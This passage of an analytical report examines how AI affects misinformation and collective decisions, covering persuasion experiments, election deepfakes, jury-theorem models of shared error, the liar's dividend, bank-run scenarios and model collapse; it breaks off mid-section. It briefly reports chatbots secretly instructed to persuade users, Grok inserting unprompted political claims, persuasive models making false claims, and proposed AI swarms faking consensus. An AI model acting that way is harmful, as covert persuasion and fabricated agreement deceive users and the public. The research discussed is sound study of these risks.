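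Views of well-known politicians are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that gain remained a month later. Political advertising, by comparison, probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin's team also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where the results were even more striking, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, the chatbots moved opinion by more than 10 points on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer voters probably had settled views.

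Lin's team told the models to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. However, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning candidates. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results did not depend on deceiving them about its purpose.

Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A persuasive chat with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the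 chatbot that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Most of the effect on signing was among people who already supported the cause before the chat.

This result weakens a common reply from sceptics, that misinformation mostly reaches people who already believe it. It may leave their beliefs unchanged and still lead some of them to act. But signing a petition is easy, and the result may not hold for riskier or more expensive acts.

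### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The experiments so far paid people to sit through a political argument. Outside a study, people can close the chat or never bring up politics. But a chatbot can also raise a subject unprompted. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once, though a company trying to influence them would presumably be more subtle.

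Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested subtle persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the ordinary chatbot users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

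| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The stealthy chatbot had few openings to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage the subject. The persuasive messages that users did see had little effect. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings saw more than twice as many of these messages as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

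Users also rated the stealthy chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That could limit a real company's influence, because people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found this effect in chats about economic misconceptions.

This is the sceptics' best evidence, and it was not available when they first made their case. But the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a determined company could also train a model to persuade. A one-point shift, if real, would matter in a close election, although the confidence interval includes zero. The arguments were about a policy and not necessarily false, so the experiment tests quiet influence in general more than false data.

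### Elections since 2024

Many commentators expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, later reviewed all 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* magazine had logged in that year's elections around the world. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

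Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI for each of the 39 deceptive cases, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. Someone using ordinary video editing made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his rival's victory by cutting out the word "not". The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated ones in misinformation about the US election. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the hard part of misleading people is reaching an audience that wants to believe you, and that AI doesn't help much with that.

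In the best-known American fake of the year, a phone call used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. For a presidential campaign, the difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars is trivial. It could matter more to someone forging a different recording for each of a thousand local elections, but he would still need people to listen.

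A reader who contributes to *WIRED* raised a good objection under Kapoor and Narayanan's posting of the essay. The database contains only fakes that somebody recognised as AI, so it would miss the best ones. The reader also complained that the essay ignored AI-generated images of failing disaster relief, which some Republican politicians had begged people to stop sharing. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the false stories about disaster relief before the election. The reader and Schneier could both be right if the images illustrated a story that would have spread without them.

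Many of the fakes may also have been harmless because their makers wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that this is why influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate. If so, the calm of 2024 depended partly on laws and social norms, which hostile governments and people who post anonymously have less reason to care about.

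Something close to the worst case happened the next year. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It drew hundreds of thousands of views within days, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Connolly still won, so the video didn't decide the result, but we can't infer from her victory how many people believed it or stayed at home because of it.

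The useful measurements for the US midterms of November 2026 were taken before the vote and cover how often people discussed it with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation. On Velez and colleagues' own service, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

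Even very persuasive chatbots can't change the overall vote much if they talk to so few voters. Suppose one voter in a hundred had a conversation as effective as the open one in the table, with a 21-point effect. The overall vote would move by about 0.2 points, or by less than 0.1 if the effect faded as quickly as it did in Britain. These figures don't cover fake videos on social media or measure whether anyone changed their vote.

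### Harm outside elections

Elections are only part of the problem. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. People saw them tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 94 of them gave a substantially false picture and that the rest were wrong only in some narrow way.

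They then used a model from an earlier four-year research project to judge whether each item could cause specific harms in eight areas, including violence and unrest, abuse, fraud, health, dealings with the police and courts, and attitudes to climate policy. They counted both an item's direct effect and its contribution to the effect of seeing similar claims repeatedly. They judged that 46 of the 112 items (41%) had substantial potential for harm and that the other 66 had little or none.

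The 46 items could have caused or contributed to harm, but the study did not establish how many did. It had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen them. The researchers also describe the 112 items as a snapshot, so the 41% does not apply to AI fakes in general. Professional fact-checkers saw potential harm in a large minority of these falsehoods, but most looked harmless to them.

In October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked, though the technology had barely featured a few years earlier. But fact-checkers choose what to check, so the figure doesn't measure AI's share of the falsehoods in circulation, let alone of what people read. It also doesn't show whether the total amount of misinformation has grown. If forgers have switched from Photoshop to AI and kept the same audience,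 AI's share of the checks will rise while the number of people misled stays the same, much as the demand argument predicts.

### Officials, experts and slow change

The sceptics are mostly right so far about voters in rich democracies. AI has added a great deal of false content, but nobody has shown a matching rise in false belief. These voters are protected mainly because they seldom have long political conversations with chatbots. Such conversations do change their opinions, and the most persuasive models produce more false claims. This protection could therefore weaken if people start to rely on chatbots for news and political advice.

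None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the slow damage that worries people who make the survival argument. If every eight weeks of stealth added another 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, a year would add about 0.22, more than half the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no sign of such a build-up, but an effect that small would be hard to see from one week to the next. In the opinion piece *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, one of the original sceptics, argues that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future but could damage democracy by steadily eroding trust in institutions.

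The experiments also recruited ordinary adults, while many of the decisions on which survival could depend belong to a few officials and experts. Much of what protects the public from false content doesn't protect these officials and experts. An official in charge of grain imports can't ignore maize yields the way most people ignore politics. She asks for the figures, reads them closely and has no partisan reason to doubt them. If she uses a chatbot to analyse them, she raises the subject herself.

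She may also be harder to fool, since she knows the subject and can check with colleagues and compare other data. A survey of voters can't show which of these matters more, and averages over thousands of people are a poor guide to small groups. A one-point shift in public opinion seldom changes anything, but one officer's refusal prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo from the submarine B-59.

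## How false data can weaken collective decisions

In the eight-week experiment with a stealthy chatbot, support for a basic income moved by about one percentage point, if at all. Even a shift that hardly matters to any one person can matter a great deal to a group that decides by majority. Groups make most of the decisions that survival could depend on.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about groups that vote between two options, one of which is correct, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet assumed that each voter has the same chance *p*, greater than one half, of picking the correct option. He also assumed that voters are independent, so learning that one voter got it right gives no clue whether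 the next one did. If both assumptions hold, larger groups are more likely to be right (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and a big enough group is almost never wrong.

For *n* voters, we add up the chances of every number of correct votes, *k*, that makes a majority, from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

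| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Majority voting amplifies a slight tendency among voters to be right or wrong. If false data lower the accuracy of each of 1,001 voters from 51% to 49%, the chance of a correct majority falls from about 74% to about 26%. Hardly any of them would notice, since each makes only one extra mistake in fifty decisions.

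The effect in this example is large because voters' accuracy starts close to 50%. If the same false data lowered accuracy from 55% to 53%, the majority would still be right 97% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. A small loss of accuracy is therefore most dangerous on questions where the typical voter already does little better than guessing.

### Errors that everyone shares

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. People who have never met can still make the same mistake because they read the same newspaper or heard the same lying witness. Correlated error occurs when many people or systems make the same mistake because they share a source.

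In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) worked out how shared evidence affects Condorcet's result. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and if the first ten wrongly conclude that it proves guilt, the eleventh probably will too. Adding jurors evens out differences in how they interpret the evidence, but it doesn't correct misleading evidence. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

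In the simplest version, a shared falsehood misleads everyone with probability *c*, and otherwise people vote as Condorcet assumed:

P(correct majority) = (1 − *c*) × P(correct majority without the falsehood)

The last term can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − *c*, however large the group is. If ten officials read the same table of invented maize yields, asking ten more to read it won't help. Discussion won't help much either, because the officials have no other evidence to share.

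Scattered errors are much less harmful, even when they do as much damage to each individual. Suppose 1,001 voters are each right 60% of the time.

| | Each voter's accuracy | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| No false data | 60% | over 99.9% |
| Unrelated lies, each voter separately fooled 10% of the time | 54% | 99.4% |
| One shared lie that fools everyone 10% of the time | 54% | 90% |

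A survey of individual voters would find the same fall in accuracy in both of the lower rows. But the group with the shared lie makes the wrong decision about eighteen times as often, because nobody is left to outvote the people the lie fooled.

A shared source can do damage even if most people don't use it. Suppose 200 of the 1,001 voters let the same chatbot decide for them, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the rest still make up their own minds. Each of the 200 has made a sensible choice, and the group's average accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. But when the chatbot is wrong, all 200 vote for the wrong side, and the majority is right only about 8% of the time. Overall, the majority's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 91%.

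The same chatbot would help a weaker group. If the other voters were right only 51% of the time, the chatbot would raise the majority's accuracy from 74% to about 90%. Relying on one good AI system therefore improves decisions when people would otherwise be close to guessing, but worsens them when the group's members had been correcting each other's mistakes.

### Fabricated consensus

People treat agreement as evidence, which is reasonable if those who agree reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a woman has no idea whether her town's reservoir is contaminated, and ten strangers who are each right 60% of the time tell her that it is. Each independent report multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so ten reports raise them to about 58 to 1. If one stranger wrote all ten messages under different names, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If a propagandist would have sent the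 messages whether or not the water was contaminated, the odds stay even.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could fake this kind of agreement on a large scale. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They argue that such agents could appear in many separate communities and give the impression that most people, on all sides, already hold some view. Citizens who judge by what their peers seem to think would then adopt the view and repeat it to others. Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk appears earlier in this report, is one of the 22 authors, but the article is about democracy, not extinction.

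The swarm could also reach people indirectly, by filling the web with text that developers later use to train AI models. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains but attracts few human visitors, so the articles are probably meant for programs that collect training data. They also worry about coordinated efforts to cast doubt on electoral commissions, courts and statistics bureaus. Such doubt would slow the repair of damage from other falsehoods.

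Schroeder and colleagues propose dangers and remedies in a policy article, which does not report an experiment with a swarm. They call the routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. The best-measured precedent they mention gives their case little support. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a propaganda operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that human operators faced.

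That reply is only partly convincing. Cheaper labour doesn't obviously widen an audience concentrated in 1% of users. That concentration looks more like the limited demand described by people who doubt that misinformation has much effect. A swarm that joined ordinary communities and talked about ordinary things might reach more people, but nobody has shown that it would.

### The liar's dividend

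False data can also do harm when nobody believes them. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what guilty people gain once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability a viewer should assign to a genuine recording being fake. Suppose half the damaging recordings in circulation are fakes, and a detector catches 80% of the fakes without ever flagging a real recording. Out of 100 recordings, 50 real ones and 10 fakes pass, so a recording that passes has a one in six chance of being fake. A politician shown in a genuine recording can exploit that doubt. If only 5% of the recordings were fakes, the chance with the same detector would be about 1%.

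Digital signatures that a forger cannot copy would remove doubt about signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. If 90% of the real recordings in the example were signed, the unsigned recordings that passed the detector would consist of 5 real ones and 10 fakes. A liar could then correctly say that most such recordings are fake, which would make it harder to believe someone who had filmed a massacre on a phone too old to sign recordings.

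Denying that a recording is real can prolong a trial even if the denial convinces no one. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could say that a recording of him giving an unlawful order used a clone of his voice. Judges who don't believe him may still have to hear a long and costly dispute between experts.

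In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work on the public. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two from each main party. In the main comparison, some then saw no response, while others saw an invented statement, attributed to the politician, that called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

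When the scandal was reported in writing, the two statements raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first study, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even members of the rival party became less hostile. The statements were much less effective when the scandal was on video. Only one of four tests found a benefit, a November 2022 test in which the politician blamed opponents, and the effect was smaller, at 0.14 standard deviations.

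It is less clear that the dividend has much to do with deepfakes. Calling a written story fake earned significantly more support than apologising, but its advantage over a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make, was small enough to be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues also found that one false claim of fakery did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, and that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. In the fifth study, which had the clearest question about belief, the share who thought the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but there was no consistent fall in the earlier studies.

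The last of these experiments took place before AI video became cheap and realistic. Between the first and the fourth study, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The researchers suggest in their summary for Brookings that false claims about video could become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows.

Claims that a recording is AI-generated have had different effects in different cases. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a damaging recording of him was AI-generated, though investigations showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared how people responded to his statement and to an actual deepfake, and found that his statement deceived relatively fewer of them. In Gabon, Schiff and colleagues write, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to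 set off a failed military coup. Such an allegation can have this effect without persuading most of the public if the people who believe it include soldiers.

### When nobody knows what others believe

Elizabeth Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security*, imagines a person who receives a text message warning of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city. Months of tension between nuclear powers make the warning plausible, but it could easily be fake, and the person has no real way to tell. If people hesitate because of this uncertainty, a true warning fails even though no one has been deceived.

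Groups have a further problem, because acting alone is often useless. Suppose five neighbouring countries can contain an outbreak only if they all close their borders. Closing costs each country 10, and containment is worth 20 to each. All five governments believe the report of the outbreak, but forged reports have become common, so each thinks there is only an 80% chance that a given neighbour believes this one.

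Even if each government expects every neighbour who believes the report to close its border, the chance that all four will close is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Closing then has an expected benefit of 8.2 and a cost of 10, so every government keeps its border open and the outbreak spreads, although nobody was fooled. If each government were 90% sure that each neighbour believed the report, the expected benefit would be 13.1 and all five would close.

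The governments all know about the outbreak, but they lack common knowledge of it because they don't know that the others know. Dependence on other people's beliefs can also make people act when they would all be better off doing nothing. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. A customer who knows that her bank is sound, and that a rumour about it is false, may still rush to withdraw her savings because she expects others to believe the rumour.

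*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated depositors in 4,900 set-ups and in further simulations with language models. Better-connected depositors were more likely to start a run, and their runs were faster, even though the banks' finances were no different. The risk of failures spreading between banks rose abruptly once enough information leaked from one bank's customers to another's. These depositors were simulated, although the model reproduced the order in which Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and regional banks got into trouble in the American banking crisis.

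### Epistemic security and an invented bank run

Researchers study these weaknesses together under the name epistemic security, which means a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and assess reliable information. For *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) held workshops with professionals from several fields to find out how those processes might fail in a crisis. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which ran the project with the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory, lists six scenarios: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

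For each scenario, the participants mapped who would want to interfere, who would respond and where the flow of information was weakest. Several problems kept coming up. Modern technology makes it easy to spread falsehoods, and the amount of information makes it hard for people to notice true and urgent messages. Closed communities reject anything that contradicts their views, and recommendation algorithms and language systems make it harder to judge a source. Because these problems overlap, fixing one can make another worse.

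Seger later led a similar project at the think tank Demos, with the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, and published the results in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). In September 2025, 30 experts from industry, universities and government developed four crisis scenarios. In one, deepfakes were used to blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack. In another, the legal system broke down because of corrupted records and unverifiable evidence. In a third, a foreign technology power used its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

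The fourth was a run on Britain's banks, which Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes step by step:

1. A hostile state gradually weakens confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible reports, trolls and targeted disinformation.
2. Small thefts from bank accounts come to light. They are real, but propagandists present them as evidence of a cover-up, and people stop trusting official reassurances.
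3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, with deepfakes of trusted financial figures adding to it.
4. People rush to withdraw and transfer money, and the banks' digital systems buckle.
5. One bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, and the public takes this as proof that the system is collapsing.

By the last step, the claim that the banks are in trouble has become true. Fact-checkers could have corrected the early reports, but they can't correct reports of a real queue or a banking app that has stopped working. Much of the disinformation also misinterprets true events, so a detector for AI-generated content would miss it.

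### Metro Bank and Southport

Seger cites a rumour about Metro Bank, a British lender, as evidence that disinformation can start a bank run. In January 2019 the bank disclosed that, through an accounting error, it had underestimated how much it needed to hold against the risk of some of its loans. By May its shares had lost 70% of their value, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019). Then a WhatsApp message told customers to empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire* reports that this grew into rumours that the bank would not open on Monday and that customers would lose anything still in their boxes.

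The Independent's *Metro Bank says customers’ money safe after WhatsApp rumour sparks panic* reported that hundreds of people queued at branches in west London, and that photographs of the queues spread the panic. Bloomberg News' *A WhatsApp Rumor Challenges a Challenger Bank* (2019) put the number in the tens. Schraer's *Metro Bank queues after social media 'rumours'* (2019) explained that many had come about their safe deposit boxes, which were not covered by the guarantee that protected savings of up to £85,000. People whose savings were covered had a good reason not to care what other customers believed.

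Judging by the bank's own figures, the rumour appears to have done little lasting damage. Metro Bank (2019) told investors that it had lost a net £2 billion in deposits in the first half of the year, mainly from commercial customers and in large part from a few big accounts. Retail deposits rose by £400 million over the same period. Total deposits were growing again by June, and the bank raised £375 million from investors, who had offered almost three times as much. The companies that withdrew money had a real accounting error to worry about, so it would be wrong to blame the whole outflow on WhatsApp. The episode supports the early part of the scenario, in which a false rumour builds on a true problem and people queue, but it came nowhere near the later stages.

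In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in the English town of Southport. False claims that he was an illegal migrant spread online, and rioters in Southport and around the country attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, said that "dangerous fictions" about the killer had helped to spark the unrest, according to PoliticsHome. About Manchester reported that the police needed an estimated 40,000 extra officer shifts in ten days and made more than 1,500 arrests.

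The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) found that legal limits on what the police could disclose had created an "information vacuum" in which disinformation flourished. Many people were looking for the same missing fact at the same time, and the same false answer reached them. This resembles the shared falsehood in the jury model, except that a riot does not require a majority, since a few thousand people are enough.

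Neither case depended on AI. The Metro Bank rumour was an ordinary message sent before chatbots were widely used, and anyone could have made up the claim about the Southport killer in a few seconds. The cases show that a falsehood can set off collective action, but not how much more often this happens when falsehoods are easy to produce.

### Possible is not the same as likely

Seger argues that the bank run has not happened only because the right combination of factors has not yet occurred, but that would be true of almost any disaster. If the first of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening, and each later step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 33% chance. At 50% per step, it has a 3% chance. Every step could look plausible in either case, and the exercise gives no reason to choose between the two figures.

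A detailed scenario is always less likely than the general kind of event it illustrates. A bank run could start in many ways that the experts did not describe, so the overall risk of one is higher than the probability of that scenario. Seger also says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those in Southport. These successes are some evidence for the exercises, but a fair test would include the misses. The 2020 list also included ethnic cleansing and economic collapse, which Britain has so far avoided.

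### Real voters and real institutions

The jury theorem is open to a similar objection, because real voters never met its assumptions. They differ in ability, and long before AI, millions of them got their facts from the same evening news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible. Collective decisions were therefore already imperfect, and the question is whether AI makes shared mistakes more frequent, or spreads each one to more people, than newspapers and television did. Answering that requires evidence beyond the theorem, and a highly accurate chatbot might do better than newspapers did.

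Many political choices also have no correct answer that everyone could recognise, so the theorem describes only part of politics. This limit matters less for threats to survival, because whether an outbreak is real or missiles are on their way is a question of fact, even if what to do next is not.

A stronger objection is that states rarely decide such things by a vote of the whole public. They use institutions that filter information first. Courts limit what evidence a jury may hear, scientists repeat experiments, journalists check facts and intelligence analysts review each other's work. If a shared falsehood would otherwise mislead a group 10% of the time, a filter that catches nine in ten of these falsehoods raises the ceiling on the group's accuracy from 90% to 99%, a far bigger improvement than any number of extra voters could bring.

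But the filter has to make different mistakes from the source it is checking. If a reviewer checks a briefing by asking the chatbot that drafted it, the reviewer may repeat the chatbot's errors. Usually only a few people are behind the filter, and a committee of twelve with one briefing is in the same position as the jurors looking at the hair. Some collective decisions also bypass institutions, as when bank customers decide to join a queue without anyone reviewing the evidence on their behalf.

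Filters can also keep true information from people who need it. Contempt-of-court rules, which protect trials from outside influence, restricted what the police could say about the Southport killer. This left the public guessing while the false story spread.

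## How AI could erode the shared stock of knowledge

Most of the harm described so far comes from a particular falsehood, such as a rumour about a bank, and ends once people learn the truth. The survival argument also depends on harm that builds up over years, faster than institutions can repair it. Economists and computer scientists have modelled several ways AI could cause such harm by degrading the knowledge that later people and AI systems learn from, though the most alarming model involves no false data.

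### Model collapse

Model collapse occurs when AI models trained on earlier models' output lose accuracy and diversity. It is a concern because developers train language models largely on text from the web, and more and more of that text comes from AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from a sample of more than 5 million pages that AI-generated text appeared on almost no web pages before 2022 and on nearly a quarter by August 2026.

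Rare facts are the first to disappear when AI models are trained on other models' output. Suppose one of 1,000 real medical records describes a certain disease. A developer trains a model on those records, has it write 1,000 new ones, trains the next model only on the new ones, and keeps repeating this. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no case of the disease. Once one batch has no cases, no later batch will have any either. By the fifth batch, the chance of this is 73%. The collection then misleads by omission, even if no record in it contains a medical error.

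*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made the problem famous. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

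Later work has mostly confirmed that keeping human data prevents the worst degradation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models made more errors every time. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Image models trained on accumulated data did slightly worse, and the faces they generated gradually lost details such as glasses. Other researchers had already proved that, for a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate instead, the same model's error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …).

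Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the previous paper, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the model had got worse, while another said it had avoided collapse because it had stopped getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the catastrophic versions of collapse, but they take the loss of rare data seriously.

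*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, a proof that synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even if they make up only 0.1% of the set. The model would not get worse, however. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that careful selection of synthetic data can reverse the damage and improve performance, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a regular supply of new real data prevented collapse.

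Nearly all the experiments use small models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) still uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, and leaves open whether its results hold for larger models. The best evidence about large models is that they improved greatly in the same years that AI text spread across the web. A developer whose new model is worse can also keep selling the old one, at least until it is out of date. AI text is also least common on the pages best connected by links, and less common on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites.

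A general collapse of AI therefore looks unlikely. Losing rare cases matters more for survival, because new pandemics and false missile warnings are rare, and a model could get worse at recognising them while its average test scores went up.

### A game with three choices

People may use AI too much even if its quality falls only moderately. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how, using a game in which people work in pairs on a joint product and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part themselves, have AI do it or do nothing, and over time people copy whichever choice leaves people best off. AI work starts out as good as human work but gets worse as more people use AI.

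In one of their examples, a person's work is worth 2.25 to each partner. Working by hand costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. Two people who both work by hand therefore get 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 each. If a share *x* of the population uses AI, the total value of one person's AI work is:

*a* = 4.5 − 2*x*

| Average payoff | Nobody uses AI yet | Half use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Using AI | 3 (for the first user) | 2.25 |
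| Doing nothing | 2.25 | 2 |

The first person to use AI saves 0.5 and loses nothing, so others follow. When half the people use it, *a* has fallen to 3.5, and an AI user contributes 1.75 to each partner instead of 2.25. That cancels out the saving, so nobody gains by switching either way. Everyone now gets 2.25, 10% less than before AI existed.

Baumann and colleagues prove that people always end up worse off when they would have done the task without AI and some of them still do it by hand. But the loss can't exceed the 0.5 that each user saves, and it shrinks if quality deteriorates faster. If quality fell twice as fast, people would give up on AI sooner, only a quarter would use it, and the loss would be 0.125. A little AI use would raise the average payoff, which by the paper's formula peaks at about 2.53, when one person in eight uses AI. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would do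 by hand.

Habits can make the loss much larger. The paper considers people who must use the same method for two tasks, a chore that suits AI and creative work that doesn't. With the paper's parameters, AI lowers their welfare by 6% if they spend all their time on creative work, and by 48% if the chore takes up 56% of their time. This is an extreme case, since most people can use AI for a chore like transcription and still write their own novels.

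The deterioration is an assumption of the game, and the experiments with accumulated data suggest that developers can prevent much of it. The loss in the game is also bounded because people can always go back to working by hand as well as before. If they forgot how, the loss could be larger.

### When accurate advice destroys knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a world in which people forget. In a knowledge collapse, a community's shared knowledge shrinks because people stop doing the learning that replenishes it.

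A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Working through a difficult case teaches the doctor about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. But doctors decide how hard to study based on how much it helps their own patients, and ignore the benefit to everyone else, which is called a learning externality. If AI gives accurate advice about each patient, doctors study less and the profession learns less.

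Meanwhile the world changes, and old knowledge goes out of date. The model measures general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when the community's best estimate is less uncertain. If *L* is what people's learning adds in each period and *D* is how much the world changes, then:

next period's *X* = 1 / (1/(*X* + *L*) + *D*)

Here is what happens to a community that starts at *X* = 5, with *D* = 0.1:

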